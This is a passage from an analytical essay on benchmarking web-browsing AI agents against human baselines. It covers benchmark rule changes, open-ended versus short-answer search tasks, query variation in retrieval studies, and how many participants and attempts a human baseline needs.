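| What used to vary | Rule in Emergence WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| Website | The task names the website, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as a failure |
| Dates | A script sets dates a fixed number of days in the future |
| Time of day | "Open at 10:00 AM" replaces "open now" |
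| CAPTCHAs | A person may solve one if it blocks a website that the task requires |
| Retries | Allowed only after outside problems, such as a website outage |
| Marking | Two people judge each attempt against written criteria |

They also recommend running agents from a US IP address, because websites show different pages in different countries. The two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of attempts.

Operator scored 68.6% under these rules, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Its scores ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. Part of the drop came from harder tasks, because Akkil and colleagues replaced the roughly 15% of original tasks that they estimated were too easy. One was to find the men's 100 metres world record, which a language model can probably give from memory. If Operator had passed all of the easy tasks and failed all of their replacements, that alone would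 have lowered its score from 87% to about 72%. Most of the authors work at Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, but their criteria are public and other researchers can check the results.

These rules make it easier to compare agents with each other. To compare agents with people, people would have to take the same version at around the same time, and Akkil and colleagues report no human score. The comparison is easier with WebArena because researchers can restore its self-hosted websites to the pages that the students used in 2023. BrowseComp's answers are meant to stay the same, but the pages that reveal them can disappear, and new pages can make the answers easier to find.

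The choice of websites can affect scores even more than the date. Yuan and colleagues note that Browser Use's agent scored about 90% on WebVoyager but only 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers far more websites.

### Does a human failure mean that a task is impossible?

Cheng and colleagues use WebArena-Lite because, they say, people completed only 78% of the original WebArena tasks, so "many of these cannot be performed". This misreads the human score. The 78% comes from students who attempted 170 of the 812 tasks and failed 37 of them. The other 642 tasks have no human result.

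A single failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Even a person with a 50% chance of completing a task will fail three independent attempts in a row one time in eight. The students' recordings show that in about half of the failures, the student had misread the request or left something out, so a more careful attempt might well have succeeded.

The inference can be misleading. Suppose that 5% of WebArena's tasks were impossible to pass and that people completed 82% of the others. Their overall score would be about 78%, as in the real study, but only about 23% of the tasks they failed would be impossible. The remaining failures would be human mistakes.

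Agents have since provided direct evidence against a 78% ceiling. If 22% of the tasks in the human study were impossible, no agent could score more than 78% on them. Oyamada and colleagues' agent scored 80.4%, and three people had verified each verdict. The margin is small, but developers can learn more from the individual tasks, because any task that a student failed and an agent completed is possible.

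Cheng and colleagues were right that some of WebArena's tasks had faults. *WebArena Verified* later repaired ambiguous instructions and incorrect checks by inspecting the tasks, which is a much better method than counting human failures. Developers who believe that 78% is the maximum will think an agent at 75% is almost finished, when it may still be failing a quarter of the tasks for reasons they could fix.

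### Why large gaps are more convincing than small ones

An imperfect comparison can still be informative. In 2023, GPT-4 completed 14.4% of WebArena's tasks and the students completed 78.2%. Suppose the checker had lowered GPT-4's score by 12 points by wrongly failing it on some tasks, the average shortfall that Lù and colleagues later found for other agents. Suppose the students' tasks were also 7 points easier for agents than the full set, the largest difference in Oyamada and colleagues' recalculation. GPT-4 would still have scored only about 34%. Even the widest interval for the students' score, which allows for there being only five of them, starts at about 63%, so people like these students were clearly better than GPT-4 at these tasks.

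The same argument now favours agents on BrowseComp. More time for people, fewer leaks and a different search tool could narrow the 66-point gap, but are unlikely to close it. The best agents are better at finding answers to BrowseComp's questions than people searching alone for two hours.

Beating the human score on BrowseComp doesn't show that an agent is better at browsing in general, because the benchmark leaves out questions that a person could answer within ten minutes. In a hypothetical workload, 80% of the questions are easy and the rest are like BrowseComp's. If people and agents both answered 95% of the easy questions correctly, people would score about 81% overall and agents about 94%. The agents' lead would shrink from 66 points on BrowseComp to 13. If agents answered only 79% of the easy questions correctly, perhaps because some websites block them, they and people would score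 about the same.

A gap of a few points gives much less information. Oyamada and colleagues' agent led the students by 2.2 points, but the statistical uncertainty alone is larger than that. WebTactix appears to trail the students by 4 points, but it attempted all 812 tasks, and other agents scored 2.6 to 7.3 points higher on the students' tasks than on the full set. A similar adjustment would put WebTactix between about 77% and 82%, which could be slightly below or slightly above the students' score.

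Changing the conditions often affects scores by more than these gaps. Using a team of agents raised Claude Mythos 5's score by 5 points, tree search raised Project Mariner's by 7, and exploring the websites raised WebATLAS's by about 9. The choice of people matters even more. In the BreakingWeb experiment, first-attempt success on normal websites ranged from 60% to 89%, depending on the person.

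## Do questions with one short answer represent open-ended information seeking?

Questions with one short answer test only part of what open-ended searches require. In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored about twice as high as people on BrowseComp. On *Mind2Web 2*, whose tasks can have many acceptable answers, it completed 28% of tasks, while people completed 54%. Some of this reversal occurs because BrowseComp excluded questions a person could answer quickly, but an agent that outperforms people at one kind of search may still do worse than they do at another.

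### What a short-answer checker can measure

A search is open-ended when nobody has fixed the goal, the sources, the stopping point or the form of a good answer in advance. For *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) wrote 180 short stories about people who need information. In one, a tourist wants to know what Thailand was originally called. In another, someone surprised that a friend in Britain has started oestrogen treatment wants to learn more about its use there. In a third, a resident of a city with a new zero-waste policy wants to know which recycling projects have succeeded and what counted as success for them.

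The tourist's search ends with a name, while the search about oestrogen might begin with British medical guidelines and turn into a comparison of treatments. A good answer to the oestrogen search could be a short explanation or a list of questions for a doctor, but an answer that left out a serious risk would be bad even if every sentence were true. The searcher also has to decide when they know enough, because there is always another page to read.

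A short-answer checker measures some of these skills and misses others:

| What the searcher has to do | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Find a fact that is hard to locate | Whether the answer is right |
| Keep going after failed searches | Persistence, indirectly, because giving up loses the point |
| Work out what to ask | Very little, because the question stays the same |
| Cover everything important | Nothing beyond the requested fact |
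| Weigh sources that disagree | Only whether the final choice matches the stored answer |
| Decide when to stop | Stopping too early, if the answer is wrong, but not searching for too long |
| Support each claim with a source | Nothing |

### How differently people search for the same thing

Information retrieval researchers have long tested search systems with one query per topic. They run the query through several systems, and assessors judge which of the resulting documents are relevant. The 2025 paper *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* notes that using a single query keeps the judging affordable and makes the test reusable.

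Bailey and colleagues investigated what this method leaves out, using 180 stories based on topics from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Crowdsourced workers read a story, wrote the first query they would type, and estimated how many queries and useful pages they would need. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 98 workers and about 44 responses per story. These included 7,969 usable queries, 5,046 of them distinct.

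For the recycling story, 44 people wrote 25 different queries. Eleven of them chose "successful recycling projects", while one typed "council website".

The researchers ran the queries through two search methods, scored the results, and analysed the scores together with those of the systems that had taken part in TREC. They measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explained after setting aside the contributions of the others. The figure was 0.53 to 0.59 for the wording of the query, 0.19 to 0.28 for the search system and 0.11 to 0.18 for the topic. With almost 5,000 different queries, wording would appear to explain some variation by chance alone. For one of the four scores, a standard correction lowers the figure for wording from 0.55 to about 0.43, still far more than the search system's 0.16.

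Workers also differed widely in when they expected to stop. One expected to read any pages for only 5 of 65 topics, while another expected to need at least 11 useful pages for every topic. Workers expected to read more for complex topics, but differences between workers had a larger effect than complexity. These are only expectations, and the study covers only first queries. In a real search, people who began differently might reach the same pages after a few more queries.

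### Why one searcher per topic was not enough

Moffat, Scholer and colleagues found in *Pooled Evaluation Over Query Variations* that different queries bring up different documents. Given a story about the benefits of seaweed, 47 people wrote 38 different queries, and the top ten results for those queries included 153 different documents.

Researchers usually count an unjudged document as irrelevant, so a query that finds a good page nobody has assessed gets no credit for it. On 60 topics from TREC's 2003 evaluation, assessors had already judged 85% of the documents that TREC's systems ranked in their top 20, but only 56% of the documents that people's own queries brought up. Moffat and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect queries from many people when they build a test, because adding them afterwards doesn't work. A follow-up, *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations*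 (Moffat, 2016), found that the number of query variations affects how many documents need judging as much as the number of search systems does.

The same group built a new test, *UQV100*, on this principle. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues collected 10,835 queries from 263 workers for 100 stories, and 5,764 different queries remained after they corrected the spelling. Even a simple need, finding out how to get a fishing licence in Maryland, produced 53 different queries.

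Bailey and colleagues first scored these queries with TREC's existing judgments, which didn't cover every document. If the unjudged documents had been relevant, more than half of the scores could have risen by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore paid crowd workers for new judgments, usually three per document. The workers often disagreed about how useful a page was, and their agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

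These studies measured the results of queries, not whether people eventually found what they needed. But they give a good reason not to let one person's search define the right answer to an open-ended question. If a benchmark's answer key comes from one annotator, it may omit another person's equally good answer. A question with a single correct answer avoids this problem because different searches should lead to the same fact.

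### Benchmarks with more open tasks

Several benchmarks have moved towards open-ended search in different ways. For *ASSISTANTBENCH*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people for time-consuming web searches they had recently done, had crowd workers write variations, and collected more tasks from 35 experts in fields such as biology and geography. One task is to find an early-morning fitness class near a certain place in New York.

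Yoran and colleagues kept only tasks with a definite answer that was unlikely to change soon. This excluded a question about whether any Billy Joel tickets without a restricted view were available for under $100, although people often ask such questions.

AssistantBench gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. A numerical answer scores 1 − log₁₀(ratio), with a minimum of 0, where the ratio is the larger of the agent's answer and the correct answer divided by the smaller. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 200 scores 0.70 and an answer of 1,000 scores 0. This scoring is reasonable for a rough estimate of childcare costs but would be far too generous for the dose of a medicine.

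*Mind2Web 2* accepts any answer that meets the task's conditions. Its developers wrote a tree of checks for each task, and a program runs them using a language model. If the task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget, each suitable piece earns partial credit, but exceeding the budget cancels that credit. The program also checks whether the cited web pages support the answer.

The developers tested the program on 30 answers, which involved 720 basic checks, and it made seven mistakes. It was right on 99% of the checks, but a single mistake can change the verdict on a whole answer, so the mistakes could have affected up to seven of the 30 verdicts. The person who reviewed the same checks made 27 mistakes.

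The hard part of WideSearch is completeness. One task asks for the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025. Wong and colleagues found that agents were more likely to leave out correct entries than to include wrong ones, which a question about a single concert could not reveal.

*SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses specialised databases that show the relevant data only after the searcher sets the right filters, such as a region or reporting period. Each of the 50 underlying problems comes in two versions, one that spells out the steps and one that states only the goal. In one problem, the agent has to use the following year's article to find which antibody drugs from a 2023 forecast had been approved or entered regulatory review. The answer is an eight-row table.

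The best system, running on GPT-5.5, scored 66% on individual table entries but 43% on complete rows. Li and colleagues examined 156 failures and attributed 65% of them to searching the wrong part of a database or applying the wrong criteria. These mistakes are easy to miss because the figures are real but describe, for example, the wrong year.

### When users judge the agents

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) let users decide what counts as a good result. Each user entered a task, saw how two agents running on randomly chosen models handled it, and voted for one or declared a tie. The final data cover 109 tasks from 98 people.

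BrowserArena told users to avoid questions that a chatbot or a page of Google results could answer, including open-ended questions. Its tasks therefore involve little open-ended searching, even though the judging is open-ended. The votes also show only which agent did better, so an agent can win by failing less badly than its opponent.

Anupam and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace the users on a sample of 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with the original user's vote 68% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed 58% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it received only a written record of what the agents did, without the animation of their screens.

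Anupam and colleagues concluded that a sizable gap separated AI judges from people. Their data hardly support this, because the majority vote of a new group of people matched the original user's vote only 63.2% of the time. Most of the reported percentages fit 19 tasks better than 25. With 19 tasks, GPT-4o would have matched the user's vote 13 times, the new group 12 times and o4-mini 11 times, which is too close to say which was the best judge.

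Most of the disagreement between people was about ties. When the researchers excluded ties, the new group's majority agreed with the original user every time. People apparently agreed about which agent was better but not about whether the difference was big enough to matter.

The five benchmarks also differ in what they reveal about people:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What earns full marks | Human comparison |
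|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 214 | An exact match with a stored text, number or set of values | No success rate |
| Mind2Web 2 | 130 | Meeting every condition, with supporting sources | 54% success on 30 tasks, and 79% with partial credit |
| WideSearch | 200 | A table with no missing, extra or wrong entries | 20% success on 20 tasks, and 69% for complete rows |
| BrowserArena | 109 | No fixed standard, only votes between two agents | People judge the agents but don't attempt the tasks |
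| SGR-Bench | 100 | A table with the right entries in the right order | Reviewers solved tasks to check the answers, but no success rate |

In all five, the user states the goal once and the agent works towards it. None tests what happens when a searcher learns something halfway through that changes the question, as might easily happen in the search about oestrogen.

### Two good reports can differ

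When a question has one short answer and two attempts give different answers, at least one is wrong. Repeated attempts at an open-ended task are harder to score because two different reports can both be good.

The same agent can write very different reports from the same prompt. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a commercial research agent one prompt ten times. It measured the overlap between each pair of reports as the share of their distinct items that appeared in both. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations, AI models and other entities named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages cited. Two reports that each named 50 entities would have an overlap of 0.12 if they shared 11, and two that each cited 50 pages would have an overlap of 0.01 if they shared one.

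The paper concludes that the agent's choice of topics was fairly stable but its sources were not. An overlap of 0.12 is high only in comparison with 0.01, and results from one prompt can't show how the agent behaves in general. The overlap also doesn't show whether any of the ten reports was wrong.

Research tools from other companies vary too. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes giving the same prompt three times to tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the three runs, the tools cited 81, 66 and 40 different papers.

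Some of this variation comes from the search engine. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, found that identical queries sent at nearly the same time could return noticeably different results, and that the differences were larger a week apart. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents find and organise information, also found that scores varied more when agents did their own searching than when every run started from the same material. With the same material, one of its scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points. The strongest and weakest agents stayed broadly the same when agents did their own searching, so an agent's sources can change from run to run without much effect on its ranking.

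### Which differences matter

One way to score repeated attempts is to separate differences in facts, coverage and conclusions from differences in route (the searches an agent made and the pages it read). Suppose a clinic asks an agent three times to recommend booking software that costs at most $200 a month and stores its data in Europe. Products A, B, C and D qualify. Product E stores its data in Europe but costs $240 a month.

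| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying products found | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B |
| Factual errors | None | None | Gives E's price as $140 |
| Recommendation | A, the cheapest | B, the easiest to use | E |
| Overlap of sources with report 1 | – | 0 | 0.6 |

- *Route:* Reports 1 and 2 have no sources in common, but this is harmless because both got their facts right.
- *Conclusions:* Reports 1 and 2 recommend different products, and both recommendations are acceptable because the clinic didn't say whether it cared more about price or ease of use. Report 3's recommendation is unacceptable because E is over the budget.
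- *Coverage:* Reports 1 and 2 each found three of the four qualifying products, so they would get the same score. But each missed a product that the other found, and the clinic would want to know about both.
- *Facts:* The wrong price in report 3 is an error however the clinic ranks its priorities, and it led directly to the bad recommendation.

Comparing only the sources would give the wrong impression, because report 3 looks much more like report 1 than report 2 does.

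When a task has separate criteria, researchers can apply the usual measures of consistency to each one. They could measure how often the recommendation meets every requirement (two times out of three here) or how often each qualifying product appears. They would also need to measure accuracy, since an agent might leave out product D every time. Differences in route are worth recording because they affect cost and can help explain errors, but they shouldn't count as failures in themselves.

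The hard part is deciding which answers are acceptable. For a product search, someone has to compile a complete list of qualifying products, which may be out of date a week later. For a medical treatment, two careful doctors might recommend different options. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour one, a report that presents its choice as the only sensible one is flawed, even if the choice is reasonable.

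### The case for short answers

Short answers are easy to check and hard to dispute. A program can compare a name with a stored answer almost instantly. *Mind2Web 2*, by contrast, took at least 1,000 hours of work for 130 tasks, or almost eight hours per task, much of it spent writing and testing the checks. A developer whose agent gets a name wrong also can't attribute the failure to a judge's preferences. Stored answers are sometimes wrong, but other researchers can find and correct them much more easily than they can settle a dispute about preferences.

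Open-ended tasks also contain many short questions. Each entry in the table of Taylor Swift concerts is a fact with one correct value, so an agent that can't find obscure facts will not complete it. *Mind2Web 2* acknowledges that benchmarks with one stored answer per question provide "valuable signals", but objects that such questions differ systematically from what users ask.

The persistence that BrowseComp rewards may also help in open-ended searches. On *Mind2Web 2*, agents that searched for longer usually did better. Of two research agents from xAI, Grok DeepSearch took 2.6 minutes per task and scored 40% with partial credit, while DeeperSearch took 5.7 minutes and scored 52%. This fits the idea that persistence helps, though DeeperSearch may have differed in other ways.

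Persistence is easier to apply when the goal is clear. Someone working on a BrowseComp question can check a candidate against the clues and stop when everything fits. Someone comparing treatments has no such test, and reading another 50 pages may only make the answer longer. On *Mind2Web 2*, Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote about 3,400 words per answer and scored 45%, while OpenAI's Deep Research wrote about 560 words and scored 54%. On a subset of the tasks, people wrote 186 words on average and scored 79%.

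### Do scores on the two kinds of task rise together?

Scores on short-answer and more open tasks rise together to some extent, but the evidence is thin. Large differences in ability tend to show up on both. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research scored far higher than GPT-4o on BrowseComp, and its success rate on *Mind2Web 2* was 28%, compared with 6% for the simpler ChatGPT Search.

Smaller differences are less dependable, and even a large lead on short answers can disappear on broader searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's o3 scored about 27 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 when both used the better search tool. On WideSearch, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on individual table entries, at 57.9% against 52.6%, while o3 was slightly ahead on complete rows and tables. The better model for broad searches therefore depends on whether a user wants the most correct facts or a table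 without mistakes.

The ranking of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also reverses between GAIA and SGR-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 13 points ahead on GAIA, but GPT-5.5 led on SGR-Bench by 66.2% to 59.1% for individual entries. The scaffolds differed between the benchmarks, which may account for some of the change.

SGR-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because the same 11 systems attempted each problem both with and without step-by-step instructions. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.94, so systems that do well when given the steps also tend to do well when they have to work them out. But both versions of a problem have the same stored answer, so the correlation provides little evidence about tasks where the searcher must decide what a good answer is.

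Agents that do well at two kinds of search separately may still fail at tasks that combine them. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) tested agents on tasks that require both finding obscure facts and collecting many of them, and the average success rate was 2.39%. Newer agents would probably do better. To find out how well short-answer scores predict success on open-ended tasks, researchers would need to run many agents on both kinds of task with the same search tools, using tasks where scores are neither near zero nor near perfect.

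## How many people and attempts does a human baseline need?

The number of people and attempts needed depends on what the baseline is meant to measure. To estimate people's average success rate, researchers should recruit many people and have them attempt as many different tasks as possible, once each. To measure how consistent people are, they need the same people to repeat at least some tasks.

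### The case for one attempt per task

For a fixed number of attempts, one attempt per task gives the most precise average. The earlier formula for repeated runs of an agent applies to people too, with B as the variance between tasks, W as the variance between attempts at the same task, n as the number of tasks and K as the number of attempts per task:

variance of the average = B/n + W/(nK)

If the researchers collect N attempts in total, then n = N/K and the variance becomes (KB + W)/N. This grows with K, so one attempt per task (K = 1) is the best choice. Repeating a task only averages out variation between attempts, while trying a new task also averages out variation from the choice of tasks.

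Suppose the budget is 480 attempts, B is 0.10 and W is 0.07. The two variances add up to 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 78%, as in WebArena. If the attempts are independent, the standard errors are as follows:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 240 | 2 | 2.4 points |
| 120 | 4 | 3.1 points |
| 60 | 8 | 4.3 points |

In the last row, four people would each attempt all 60 tasks on two occasions. The average would be no more precise than one from 94 tasks attempted once each, but researchers could separate the effects of people, tasks and occasions. They could also separate these effects with two people and 120 tasks, but a sample of two gives very little information about how much people differ.

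Single attempts also avoid practice effects.

The argument for K = 1 assumes that the researchers want to generalise to other tasks. If their claim is only about a benchmark's 60 tasks, the B/n term drops out. Eight attempts per task would then give a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 3.4 points for one attempt.

### Why the number of people matters

Attempts are not independent if a few people make all of them. In BreakingWeb, people's underlying success rates appeared to have a standard deviation of around 10 points. With that spread, the standard error would be 5.3 points if four people split 480 tasks between them, compared with 1.9 if everyone had the same underlying success rate. If four people made eight attempts at each of 60 tasks, the spread would raise the error from 4.3 to 6.6 points. Splitting the 480 tasks among 48 people, with ten each, would give an error of 2.3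 points.

The next table shows how large a study must be to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between people's success rate and an agent's. It treats the agent's rate as known exactly, so real studies would need to be larger.

| True gap | Attempts needed if each has a new person and a new task | Fewest people needed, however many tasks each attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 133 | 8 |
| 5 points | 533 | 32 |
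| 2 points | 3,332 | 196 |

For a gap of 5 points, 60 people could each do 18 different tasks. At the pace of BreakingWeb's participants, this would take about 23 hours in total. The last column is only a rough guide because the 10-point spread comes from four people. If the true spread were 5 points, researchers would need a quarter as many people.

By this estimate, WebArena's five students were too few to detect even a 10-point gap reliably.

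### What 480 attempts would cost

The cost of a human baseline depends mostly on how long the tasks take. BreakingWeb's median first attempt on a normal website took 75.7 seconds, GAIA's questions took people about 6 to 17 minutes, and BrowseComp's trainers had up to about two hours per question.

| Pace | Time for 480 attempts | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $50 to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
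| BreakingWeb | About 10 hours | $100 | $500 to $1,000 |
| GAIA | 48 to 136 hours | $480 to $1,360 | $2,400 to $13,600 |
| BrowseComp | Up to 960 hours | Up to $9,600 | Up to $48,000 to $96,000 |

Zhang and colleagues paid their participants the lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the higher rate as the base pay of the professionals who test tasks for METR, a research non-profit that measures AI agents mainly on software tasks. The first row is probably too low because it uses a median, which gives no extra weight to a few very long attempts. Recruiting and supervising people would increase the cost in all three rows.

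Cost is therefore a good reason not to repeat all of BrowseComp, but a weak one for short tasks on self-hosted websites.

### Repeating only some of the tasks

Researchers can measure consistency and still get a precise average by repeating only some of the tasks. With 480 attempts, they could have people attempt 400 tasks once and then repeat 80 of them. If enough people took part, the standard error of the first-attempt average would be 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 points if all 480 attempts were on different tasks.

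The 80 repeats would give a rough estimate of consistency. If people's two outcomes matched on 86% of the repeated tasks, the estimate would be 0.72, with a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.87.

To learn how much people differ, the researchers could repeat 80 of the 320 tasks twice, once with the same person and once with someone new. If the same person's outcomes matched on 86% of the repeated tasks and two people's outcomes matched on only 72%, differences between people would explain the gap. The standard error of the average would then be 2.3 points.

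The tasks to repeat should be chosen at random, perhaps within groups of similar tasks. For their human study, Yin and colleagues chose four tasks at each of five difficulty levels on each of seven websites. Some combinations of website and difficulty are more common than others in the full benchmark, so they weight each combination by its number of tasks there when they estimate how well people would do on all 519. Repeating only the tasks that people failed, as Zhang and colleagues did, would measure how often people recover from a failure rather than how consistently they perform.

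### Limiting the effects of practice

A delay of days or weeks between attempts gives people time to forget the details of a task, but it is unclear how long is enough. During a longer delay, people may learn something new, or a live website may change.

Leaving a delay between a person's first and second attempts works badly for questions with one short answer. Someone who spent two hours finding the title of a conference paper may still remember it a month later, so the second attempt needs a different question of the same kind.

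An equivalent variant keeps the task but changes the details. For example, someone who returned a lamp on the first attempt might return a kettle on the second. WebArena's templates readily provide such variants, though some tasks from the same template are much harder than others. BreakingWeb's software can also generate new names, records and starting conditions for the same task. Yin and colleagues used this feature to check their agent results, but people always repeated the task with identical details.

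To allow for differences in difficulty, half of the participants should start with one variant and half with the other. The average change from first to second attempt then measures the effect of practice. Researchers could subtract this effect from the average score, but they couldn't tell which individual successes were due to practice.

A warm-up task can remove another kind of practice effect. People who are still learning how to submit an answer may fail their first task for reasons unrelated to browsing.

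### Making the conditions match

Participants shouldn't learn whether their first attempt succeeded if the study measures consistency. A study of recovery from mistakes needs to give them feedback, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and should give agents the same feedback.

People and agents should have the same access to search engines, calculators and AI assistants. People could use AI tools in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR uses, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that this may have raised their scores. Studies of people using AI assistants are also useful, but they measure something different from studies of people working alone.

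Researchers should record when each attempt ended. They can then use a study with a two-hour limit to count how many people had succeeded after 10 or 30 minutes, and compare people with agents at several time limits.

An abandoned attempt is a failure, and leaving it out can raise the success rate a lot. If people succeed in 60 of 100 attempts and quickly abandon another 20, their success rate is 60%, but dropping the abandoned attempts raises it to 75%. BreakingWeb gave participants an "Abandon" button, which makes such attempts easy to identify. Researchers may have good reason to exclude someone who never tried, but they should set the rule beforehand and report the score with and without the exclusions.

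The same checker should score people and agents, and the study should have a way to find the checker's mistakes. BreakingWeb's participants could report a suspected bug, an ambiguous instruction or an unexpected but valid solution after each task, and the lead annotator reviewed every report.

### ARC-AGI-3: ten people per environment

Some benchmarks outside web browsing use many more people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Ten members of the public tried each game, once each. In total, 486 people made 2,893 recorded attempts at 414 candidate games, and 135 games made it into the benchmark.

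The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people completed every level, since the developers revised or dropped any game that fewer people solved. A game that each person had only a 20% chance of solving would pass this test 62% of the time. The 100% is therefore an answerability check, and a much stronger one than a single reference solution, but it is not a human success rate. (Six or more people solved many of the games.)

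The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with the number taken by a typical person who finished that level. If four or five people finished, it uses the third most efficient person's count. People who didn't finish don't affect this number, so an agent that reaches "human parity" has matched typical finishers, not everyone who tried.

The score is the square of the human action count divided by the agent's, up to a cap, so it depends on which finisher's count is used as the baseline. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% if the human count is 10, and 36% if it is 12. This is a good reason to test ten people rather than one.

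The study also shows how hard it is to motivate people well. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to look for easier ones, and the foundation excluded these sessions. It also counted a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, which leaves out anyone who gave up almost at once. Both rules make sense for measuring efficient play, but they would inflate a success rate.

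If each participant received at least one fee, the study cost at least $56,000, or about $19 per recorded attempt. Kapoor and colleagues spent less than $2 per attempt testing agents.

### METR: several people time each task

METR measures how long people take to complete tasks. It then estimates an agent's *time horizon*, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

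*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each METR task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours (√(1 × 4)). If two others give up after eight hours, the length is still two hours because METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean.

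Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are for people in general. Testers also earn a bonus for being the fastest, which pushes the times down further. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts doing their own jobs, because the testers don't know the project. More testers would not remove these biases.

Even a well-funded organisation can't get several people to attempt every task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Having four people spend eight hours on each of the 31 would take 992 hours and cost about $50,000 to $99,000 in base pay.

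METR runs each agent six times per task, so it can describe the agent's consistency. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR can't produce the same breakdown for an individual person, because the human attempts at each task come from different people.

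Motivation is also a concern. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, its author considered how the estimated date for AI to reach human level would change if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The date moved from early to late 2026.

### Other ways to assign people to tasks

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in visual worlds, summarises the human studies behind several other benchmarks. Three of them illustrate different ways to spend a budget:

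| Benchmark | People | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | 2 computer science graduate students | Both attempted all 170 tasks, with the same limit of 100 actions as the agents |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Everyone answered all 388 questions |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes each |

GameWorld's study matches the agents' conditions well, but two people are too few to represent other people. If people differed as much as they did in BreakingWeb, the choice of participants alone would give GameWorld's average a standard error of 7 points, compared with 2.5 points for Baby Vision and about 1 point for AI GameStore. AI GameStore's design is closest to the best one for estimating an average, although two minutes may be too short for some players to learn a game.

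A large sample can still be drawn from the wrong population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which would suit a claim about people in general. For a claim about replacing trained office staff, a smaller sample of trained office staff would be better.

### What reporting standards require

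Readers can judge a human baseline only if its developers explain how they produced it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Three of the items concern human baselines:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
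|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing the statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Incentives, time typically spent per question, and any problems such as poor motivation |

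Developers who have no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for chemical and biological tests, but they say many of its points apply to other fields. Nothing in these three items is specific to chemistry or biology.

The standard covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the study, so a test of five people with one attempt per task could earn full credit. For AI models, developers must state the number of runs to earn full credit, but the items on people don't explicitly require the number of attempts per task. A web benchmark's report should include that number and say whether the same person made all the attempts at a task.

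*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general proposal, covers some of what is missing. It recommends that developers justify their sample size and number of runs, report the smallest difference they could detect, and explain whether the results are independent.

### WebDS: what does 90% (±3%) mean?

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al., 2025) reports one of the better-matched human baselines for web agents. Its 870 tasks involve finding data on websites and analysing it, for example by calculating how much the tempo of popular songs varies. Six people with data science experience used the same websites and tools as the agents. They had up to 30 minutes per task and could do one warm-up task first. Their success rate was 90% (±3%).

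The researchers randomly drew two separate sets of tasks and gave each person one of them. If they divided the people equally, three people attempted each task. This is better than WebArena's single student per task, but Hsu and colleagues don't state how many tasks each set had or what the ±3% refers to. The possibilities differ a lot:

- If it is a 95% margin of error, the study needed about 384 independent attempts, or 64 per person. At half an hour each, that would be 32 hours of work per person.
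- If it is one standard error, about 100 attempts would be enough, or 17 per person.
- If it is the standard deviation of the six people's scores, it describes how much they differed, and the standard error from that source would be only about 1.2 points.

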